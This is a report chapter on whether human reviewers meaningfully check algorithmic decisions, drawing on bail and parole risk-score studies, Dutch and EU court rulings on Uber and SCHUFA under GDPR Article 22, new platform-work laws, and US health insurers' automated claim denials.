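### Two trials with judges

In much of the United States, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone awaiting trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the most widely used tools, uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

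*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the assessment if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise. The judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out, and release on a signed promise to return to court. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year.

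Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table compares the two, using figures for Wisconsin from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge agreed with the PSA without seeing it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA after seeing it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
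| Judge was stricter than the PSA after seeing it | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient than the PSA after seeing it | 17.1% | 5.6% |

In each trial, agreement with the tool was only about six percentage points higher when its recommendation was shown. The Wisconsin judge agreed with the tool in three-quarters of cases, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the rate does not by itself show that the judge was deferring to the tool. Few of the other organisations in this report have a comparable figure for what their staff would have decided without a tool.

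Most of the overrides in Wisconsin spared the defendant cash bail, whereas Utah's judges were stricter, rejecting 72% of the recommendations for release but only 16% of the others. The Wisconsin judge held a hearing, where a defence lawyer could describe the person's job, family and ties to the area. Utah's judges heard from neither side and decided from a file containing the charges, the police officer's account and any criminal records they looked up. The lack of a hearing might explain their strictness, but the trials also differed in their judges, defendants and local rules.

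### Did the recommendations reduce errors?

The Wisconsin researchers could not count unnecessary bail decisions directly, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. But they could compare the two groups because assignment was random.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, X, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Of these X people, the judge releases 600 without bail when not shown the PSA and 620 when shown it. Unnecessary bail is therefore imposed on X − 600 people in the first group and X − 620 in the second, so seeing the PSA prevents 20 unnecessary bail decisions whatever X is.

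In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the overall error rate, unnecessary bail or releases that ended badly. They also estimated that following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decision to the judge. The judge therefore seems to have spared some defendants unnecessary bail by disagreeing with the PSA.

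Whether the judge outperformed the tool overall depends on how much weight each type of error gets. When the researchers measured errors by missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary bail decision was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that ended in a missed date. In Utah, the case for showing judges the PSA generally grew stronger as the researchers gave more weight to the downsides of bail, because judges imposed bail more often when they did not see the PSA.

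Another important limit of the Wisconsin result is that a single judge handled all the cases, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The trial provides much evidence about that judge but little about how others would respond. The judge also saw cases both with and without the PSA and may have learned to estimate its recommendations, which would have made the two groups more alike.

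### Tools that lost influence

Judges' use of a tool can also change over time. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk assessment overnight. Releases without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

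Virginia gave judges a tool to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that its influence on sentences declined over time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites this decline as evidence against automation bias. Such bias would presumably have grown as judges became used to the tool.

RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* concludes that pretrial risk assessment tools have done little to reduce cash bail or detention because judges frequently ignore them. In *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, Shang (2025) cites research by the Data Collaborative for Justice showing that judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations either. The judges were also inconsistent across racial groups.

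Albright found similar problems in Kentucky bail decisions. Fogliato and colleagues report that judges there were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was black. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention. The Allegheny workers, however, had narrowed the gap their tool alone would have produced, so frequent overrides can reduce or increase disparities.

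### Not deferring is different from overriding well

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on algorithms. Their review was not systematic, and most of the studies came from the United States. They also report that judges in the Wisconsin trial followed the PSA 70% of the time when they received it. The correct figure is 75.5%, and 70% is the rate of agreement when judges had not seen it. The error doesn't undermine their conclusion, since the recommendation changed few decisions.

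Some evidence from Maryland points the other way. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases in which people, rather than software, had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. They found that judges gave more lenient sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An average across both kinds of error could hide this difference.

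This is compatible with Green's view that overrides are often harmful, because a judge can be free of automation bias and still override correct recommendations, as Reviewer C did in the earlier example.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who handled randomly assigned bail cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The researchers collected details from the case reports to see what the two groups were responding to. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

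Both groups apparently used information beyond the algorithm's recommendation, but only one group chose information that improved its decisions. This explanation is tentative because there were so few judges. It implies that an average for a whole court could hide both good and bad reviewers.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges who decided without an algorithm and found that they gave too much weight to the current charge. The judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they often treated low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. A judge who overrides a recommendation because of the charge could make either mistake. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. That algorithm was much more complex than the PSA, so these results do not conflict with the Wisconsin finding that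 the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in the state of Georgia use a score from 1 to 10 to decide how closely to supervise people after prison. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between these levels. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises them.

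Officers overrode the recommendation in 26% of these cases, choosing stricter supervision for 15% of people and lighter supervision for 11%. After adjusting for differences such as criminal history, the researchers found that stricter overrides were associated with a re-arrest rate five to eight percentage points lower over three years. Lighter overrides were not associated with a significant difference in re-arrests.

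These results look encouraging, but they do not establish that officers chose the right people, because closer supervision might reduce crime among almost anyone. If so, moving randomly chosen people to closer supervision could have worked as well. The overrides that relaxed supervision are more informative about officers' choices. If closer supervision does reduce crime, officers who relaxed it without increasing re-arrests may have identified people who needed less of it.

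Officers also didn't choose at random whom to supervise more strictly. The people they chose were slightly older and had fewer previous arrests for drug and property offences, although they had more convictions for violence. Some of them might have been less likely to be re-arrested anyway. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the bias probably runs the other way, because officers would reserve stricter supervision for people they considered more dangerous. That is plausible, but the study can't rule out either bias. Officers were randomly assigned to parolees, but this doesn't solve the problem because each officer still chose whom to supervise more closely.

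### Why do some officials override more?

No study has compared these groups directly, and their override rates measure different things. The table includes only features that might help explain the differences.

| Staff | Overrides | Information beyond the tool's output | Conditions for overriding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish job-centre clerks | Under 4% of profiles | Interview with the person | Typed justification |
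| ICE officers, 2022–23 | 3.5% of detention recommendations | Interview and case records | Written reasons and a supervisor's decision |
| Allegheny call workers | 34% of flagged calls | Caller's account and county records | Supervisor's approval |
| Wisconsin judge | 24.5% of recommendations | Hearing and police statement | None, as the tool was advisory |
| Utah judges | 51.7% of recommendations | Police statement and criminal records | None, as the tool was advisory |

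Judges may override more often because they have higher status than clerks and do not take orders from the people who design or buy the tool. Hausman gave a similar reason for ICE officers' reluctance to release people. But researchers have not tested this by varying status or independence within the same job. Status and independence alone do not explain override rates, since the Allegheny workers were ordinary employees and still overrode a third of flags.

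Researchers have done more to test access to extra facts, but it seems to affect the quality of overrides more than their number. People in the Swiss experiment often adjusted recommendations without any extra facts, while Polish clerks met each unemployed person and seldom changed a profile. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that extra facts help only officials who know which ones matter. In Allegheny, workers could check the correct records when the score was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues think this may have been important but could not test it, because every worker had the same access.

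Time may also explain the difference. Polish clerks were rushed, while the Allegheny workers may have had time to look through a family's records. Laboratory studies have linked time pressure to over-reliance on automated advice, but none of the studies of officials described here varied the time available. Utah's judges had a high override rate even though they decided without hearings, so frequent overrides do not require a long procedure.

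Fear of blame might make staff override in the stricter direction. A call worker who screens out a report may later learn that the child was seriously harmed, and a judge may release someone who then commits a violent crime. Unnecessary investigations and unnecessary bail attract less attention. This explanation would fit the strict overrides in Utah and at ICE, but not the Wisconsin judge, who was usually more lenient than the tool. It remains conjecture, and the laboratory evidence on accountability is mixed.

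The effort of overriding may also affect how often people do it, since judges could ignore the PSA. In Allegheny, the only sign of deference appeared when a worker needed a supervisor's approval to disagree, but that evidence comes from 41 calls. The county could test this explanation by requiring approval for a random half of the calls near the threshold of 18, then comparing how often workers investigated the calls in each half and what they found.

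## Drivers dismissed by platforms and the legal test of human involvement

Researchers can compare thousands of cases to study how officials use a tool, but a court usually has only a few claimants and the organisation's own account of what its staff did. Two Dutch courts examined the same human review of drivers' accounts at the ride-hailing company Uber and reached opposite conclusions.

### Why companies add a reviewer

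Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

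If an employee takes a real part in the decision, neither Article 22 nor those safeguards apply. This gives companies a reason to involve someone, but paying an employee to click "confirm" on whatever the software proposes costs less than paying them to examine each case.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision is still automated.

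When a human reviews an automated decision, the person affected can also lose the right to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, describes how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to fully automated decisions. He objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020. The court's reading creates a practical problem because a person may need information about the algorithm's logic to show that the reviewer did nothing.

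### What Uber said its staff did

The deactivation case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious behaviour. For example, it might flag a driver for "cancellation fraud" if they repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time.

Uber said its risk team then investigated each flag. Its internal protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's output, and two employees had to agree before closing an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted, based on Uber's explanation, that this was meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

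That month the same court also found that Ola, a similar company, had fully automated one of its decisions about drivers and had to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Court of Appeal overturned the Uber ruling for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown the staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several gaps in the evidence counted against the company:

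- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.
- The messages to these drivers accused them of fraud without describing what they had done.
- Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a temporary block and before a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.
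- Uber's own privacy statement described the deactivation of users involved in fraud as an automated decision.

Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that the court also considered the risk team's location in Kraków, Poland. The location is weak evidence by itself, because someone in Kraków can telephone a driver in London, but it matters more when nobody called the driver.

The court did find human involvement sufficiently plausible for the remaining driver, because Uber had told him what behaviour led to the deactivation and had interviewed him beforehand. An interview gives a reviewer the chance to learn something missing from the software's data, but someone who had already decided, or who had no power to keep the account open, could have held the same interview.

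The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that staff had followed it for these drivers. Its ruling does not establish that the risk team approved every flag without checking it. If the team did investigate, case notes or a count of the drivers it had cleared might have changed the result.

The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the information they had asked for. According to Metikoš, it required Uber to explain the factors in the decision and their relative weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records penalties of €584,000 in the case of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day.

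### Suspensions that came before any review

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions and inadequate information about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions it lists are temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

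In the fraud suspensions, the software blocked drivers first, whereas in the 2023 case Uber claimed that employees had reviewed the flags before it closed the accounts. The regulator therefore did not need to judge the quality of any review that might follow a suspension. Even a short block stopped drivers from earning through the app.

Uber disputes parts of this account. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* also reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision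 when the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarised the case on 8 October.

Uber also faces a Dutch collective action over how its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The foundation bringing the case alleges in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber makes these decisions without human intervention and in breach of Article 22. Economists it hired estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The court has yet to test these claims.

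Nobody could thoughtfully review every ride offer while a passenger waits, so human reviewers would have to examine the rules for pay and ride allocation, or individual results after a driver complains.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The new text would let a company rely on software alone even if a person could have made the decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). That would make it easier to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract. PPC Land suggests that the regulator's analysis of Uber would have been different under this text.

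The change may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) suggests that an early draft compromise among national governments removed it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators provisionally agreed the package's separate AI proposal on 7 May. But the wording of Article 22 was still unsettled when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August. The UK has already replaced its own version of the article.

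### When the score is the decision

One firm can also calculate a score that another firm's employee acts on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. When a person with a poor score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described only the basics and treated the rest as a trade secret.

SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, because the lender decides whether to grant credit. The lender could say that its employee had decided and that it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. According to Biber, the Advocate General, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice, warned that this would leave a gap in people's protection. He considered the lender's part in such a case purely formal, because the score largely determined the lender's decision.

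The Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee is involved at the end of the process. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

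The Court set no threshold for "strongly", leaving unclear how the ruling applies when a lender combines a score with income, rent and existing debts. The same score could be an automated decision at a lender that rejects everyone below a cut-off, but not at one that reads the whole file. A credit agency may not know how much weight each lender gives its scores, although its own legal duties depend on that.

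It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to scores that a company produces for its own staff. Uber's software and risk team belonged to the same business, so Uber could not claim that another firm held the missing information. But a fraud flag can determine an employee's decision as much as an outside score can, with the same effect on the driver.

The ruling may also apply to companies other than large credit agencies. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

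### What newer laws require

Parts of the EU's Platform Work Directive also cover decisions that software only supports, so platforms gain less by adding a nominal reviewer. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027.

| | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed | Employees |
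| Decisions a person must make or check | Restricting, suspending or closing an account, ending the contract, and equally harmful decisions | Discipline or termination |
| The person's task | Make the decision | Corroborate a decision that relies primarily on software |
| Reviewer's qualifications | Competence, training and authority to override | None specified |
| Information for the worker | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | A notice with the decision, and a description of the worker's own data on request |
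| Review at the worker's request | A written reply within two weeks | No such right |

The Directive also requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight, and protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing the job. Fear of such penalties can discourage staff from overriding a tool. The Directive does not say how much work a person must do before closing an account, so regulators and courts may still have to decide whether a quick click is enough.

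SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on software must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The law does not define "corroborate", which ordinarily means to find evidence that supports something. The reviewer can use personnel files, examples of work or interviews with witnesses, as well as the data that produced the software's output.

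This last option could make the check circular. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver because GPS records show ten stops of more than 40 minutes. A reviewer finds the ten stops in the same records and confirms the recommendation. The records show that the stops happened, but not whether the driver was resting or waiting for a warehouse to unload the van.

An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, but the final law omits those words. Employers will be able to argue that legislators chose a less demanding check. The law bars an employer from using the software's output if the reviewer finds it incomplete or misleading, and workers can reply that a reviewer who looks only at the software's data could not tell whether it was.

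SB 947 is stricter about proof. Once someone shows in a case about these rules that an employer used such software for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. An employer with records as thin as Uber's could lose. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also award damages and legal fees. The final law may not help many app drivers, because it covers employees and platforms often treat drivers as self-employed.

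### Evidence that separates review from formality

These rulings and laws suggest five things to examine. No law described here sets a minimum review time per case, but the time a reviewer spent can show whether they could have done the rest of the work.

| What to examine | Suggests a real review | Suggests a formality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject the output and sometimes does | Every rejection needs approval from a manager who rarely gives it |
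| Competence | The reviewer knows what the tool measures and where it fails | The reviewer can't explain what triggered a flag |
| Time per case | Logs show enough time to read the file | Approvals follow each other within seconds |
| Information beyond the score | The reviewer checks other records or contacts the person | The screen shows only a score and a "confirm" button |
| Recorded changes | The organisation can produce dated examples with reasons | The organisation has a written procedure but no examples |

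Authority and competence are the easiest parts of the test to claim on paper. Uber said it had specialist staff who could rule out fraud, and American immigration officers had the legal power to release people but seldom used it after the software stopped recommending release. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority therefore said that assessors must be able to overrule the algorithm and must actually do so when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land.

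Review times are harder to fabricate if the system records when staff open and close each file. An employee who reviews 300 flags in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that a driver's licence has expired, but not to decide whether a long detour was fraud or a response to a closed road. The average can mislead, though, because a good reviewer might clear simple cases in seconds and spend an hour on a difficult one.

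Contact with the driver was the clearest difference between the case in which the court accepted the review and the other three. Such contact is most useful when the software has inferred a motive, such as when it labels cancellations as fraud. In other cases, a reviewer might do better to check the original record than to interview the driver.

Records of staff changing decisions connect the other kinds of evidence, because they show staff using their authority in particular cases. These records can mislead if staff record reasons only when they disagree with the algorithm, as Polish clerks did. A court would learn more from complete files on a random sample of the flags staff confirmed and on every flag they rejected.

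### Could a low override rate prove that a review was a formality?

A low override rate can justify an investigation, but as the first section explained, it may mean that the tool is usually right. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of cases. Suppose a fraud tool is wrong about 5% of the drivers it flags. A flawless reviewer who checks 20 flags has a 36% chance of finding no errors (0.95²⁰), so a record of no overrides would be weak evidence of poor review. Over 200 flags, the chance drops to about 1 in 28,500, so a reviewer who changed nothing would almost certainly have missed mistakes.

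That conclusion depends on knowing the tool's error rate, which companies may not have measured. It also shows only that the reviewer missed errors, while the legal test is whether a person really took part in the decision. Someone can read every file carefully and still miss errors. A higher override rate would not prove real involvement either, since overrides can be random, as Reviewer C's were.

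A second review of a sample would help to show how many mistakes staff miss. Suppose staff clear 10 of 1,000 flagged drivers and confirm the other 990. A separate team then examines 200 of the confirmed cases without seeing the earlier result, and finds 18 mistakes. At that rate, about 89 of the 990 confirmations were wrong. If the 10 clearances were correct, staff caught only about a tenth of the errors. If they also approved cases within a few seconds, it would be hard to believe that they had examined them.

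Agreement with the software mattered more in SCHUFA because the Court was asking how heavily lenders relied on the score. Even there, a high rate of agreement can overstate the score's influence, as the Wisconsin trial showed. A lender that reads every file might refuse most people with low scores because the rest of the file also supports refusal. Having staff decide a sample of applications without the score would show how much it affects decisions.

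The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, plans a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. Regulators will rarely be able to tell whether a recruiter's overrides were right, but they can ask how long recruiters spent on rejected applications, what they read besides the score, and whether they ever advanced a candidate the software had ranked near the bottom.

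## Health insurance denials in the United States

Journalists investigating American health insurers obtained evidence of how long reviewers spent on each case and how closely their employer wanted them to follow the software, the kind of evidence Uber failed to give the Dutch appeal court. The staff they describe seldom departed from the software on their own initiative. Yet most patients who appeal a denial in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public Medicare scheme for older and disabled people, get it overturned.

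### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, examined internal documents and interviewed former staff, who described four steps:

1. After treating a patient, a clinic sends Cigna a claim that states the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks the pair against a list of procedures that Cigna accepts for each illness.
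3. If the pair is not on the list, the software marks the claim for denial as medically unnecessary.
4. A Cigna doctor signs the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 70 doctors over the two months.

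The savings depended on skipping the review. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials and save about $2.4 million a year. The savings work out to about $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost.

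A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't catch a mistake in the list or notice that a patient has an unusual reason for needing a test. The speed does not prove that the denials were wrong, however. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and never stops anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

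### NaviHealth's forecasts

NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth, the largest of them, bought the company in 2020. NaviHealth's nH Predict software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients, then forecasts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

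In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how staff used the forecasts. A case manager ran the software, assembled the medical records and decided whether to ask for more days or recommend that payment stop, and a company doctor made the final decision. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the software forecast 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

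NaviHealth has published no study of the software's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether it has been tested. The physician Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias, points out that earlier patients may have left because they ran out of money, or stayed because their homes were hard to get into. Even a forecast that perfectly matched past stays could therefore be a poor guide to how much care someone needs.

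Several former employees found the software helpful but objected to how managers used it. According to internal documents, naviHealth wanted case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Former staff said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late.

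UnitedHealth said medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

### How a target produces deference

The target applied to the total days for a group of patients, so staff could in principle extend one person's stay if others left early. Suppose a case manager has ten patients with forecasts of 17 days each, or 170 days in total, and one of them gets an infection and needs five more days. A 3% margin allows 5.1 extra days, which is just enough, but with a 1% margin of 1.7 days, the other patients would have to leave a combined 3.3 days early to meet the target.

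A case manager may read the whole file and correctly conclude that the patient needs more care, but still recommend stopping payment because asking for an extension puts the manager's job at risk. Training in automation bias would not help in this situation, because the manager has not trusted the software too much or overlooked anything. The doctor who makes the final decision may not hear the argument for an extension, because the person who prepares the file has a reason not to make it.

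Staff can miss such a target even when the forecasts are right on average. One case manager in the STAT series had 27 patients. If each were forecast to need 17 days, the total would be 459 days. If each patient's actual need varied independently around the forecast with a standard deviation of five days, the actual total would typically differ from 459 by about 26 days (5 × √27). A manager who gave every patient exactly the right care would then exceed the 1% margin of 4.6 days about 43% of the time.

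A 1% target would be easier to defend if it applied only to the company as a whole, because these differences would almost cancel out across hundreds of thousands of patients. The spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, but the documents included it in a case manager's individual goals, and a staff presentation showed employees' monthly results against it.

Appeals typically added several days to a patient's stay, so the target also gave staff a reason to dislike them. Former case managers said their supervisors wanted to know why a patient had appealed and had not been ready to go home.

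### Lawsuits without a verdict

No court has yet decided whether either system broke the law. The 1.2 seconds and the 1% target come from company documents that journalists saw. The claim that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement is still unproven, and UnitedHealth denies it. Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar lawsuit. Its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) says the company did not use the software to make adverse coverage decisions.

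Families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge held that federal law blocked several of their state-law claims but let the contract claims continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Those claims depend on a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains. The families could therefore win by showing that UnitedHealth did not provide the promised human review, without measuring the software's accuracy.

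In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. One way the families measure their loss is by the extra premiums they paid for a review they say they never got (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth add the defence that a court can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. In May the court had expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but it has since asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

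The Californian case against Cigna is at a similar stage. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, while allowing them to try again. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs should ask in late October for permission to represent a wider class of patients. At that point, the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

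### How many denials do appeals correct?

Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These national figures cover all prior-authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

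| Step | Calculation | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests denied | | 3,200,000 |
| Denials appealed | 12% of 3,200,000 | 384,000 |
| Denials overturned | 80% of 384,000 | 307,200 |
| Denials left in place | 3,200,000 − 307,200 | 2,892,800 |

Appeals therefore overturned a little under a tenth of all denials. The formula from the first section gives an estimate of the share of wrong denials they corrected. If insurers told every wrongly denied patient how to appeal, and those patients appealed and won at the same rates as everyone else, the result is:

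100% × 12% × 80% = 9.6%

Each assumption could be wrong. A patient may receive a letter without understanding how to appeal, which would lower the figure. People who were wrongly denied coverage may be more likely than others to appeal and to win, which would raise it.

Appeal rates can be much lower than 12%. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Most of those claims were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would rather pay than appeal. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed nH Predict denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. If so, about 18 of every 10,000 patients who were denied coverage had the decision reversed on appeal.

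### Why appeals succeed where routine review does not

An appeal can bring in information that the first reviewer never saw. A patient's doctor can send clinical notes, test results or an explanation of why the usual treatment would not work. If former staff are right that nobody opened patients' files before PxDx denials, the existing file would also be new information on appeal.

On appeal, a different person reviews the case, but a reviewer at the same company may not be independent enough. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed the records and, seven months after the test, found it had been necessary.

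Outside reviewers are not bound by the insurer's targets, but patients may have to go through several of them. Software forecast a 15-day nursing home stay for Dolores Millam, and UnitedHealth stopped paying soon after that, although her doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. She lost her appeals to the insurer and to an outside review organisation before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. By then she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

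A successful appeal does not always end the dispute. Gloria Bent twice overturned naviHealth's decisions to stop paying for her husband's care after brain surgery. A few days after her second win, the company issued a third denial, and she lost that appeal. A count of successful appeals would include both of her wins, even though her husband still had to leave the facility.

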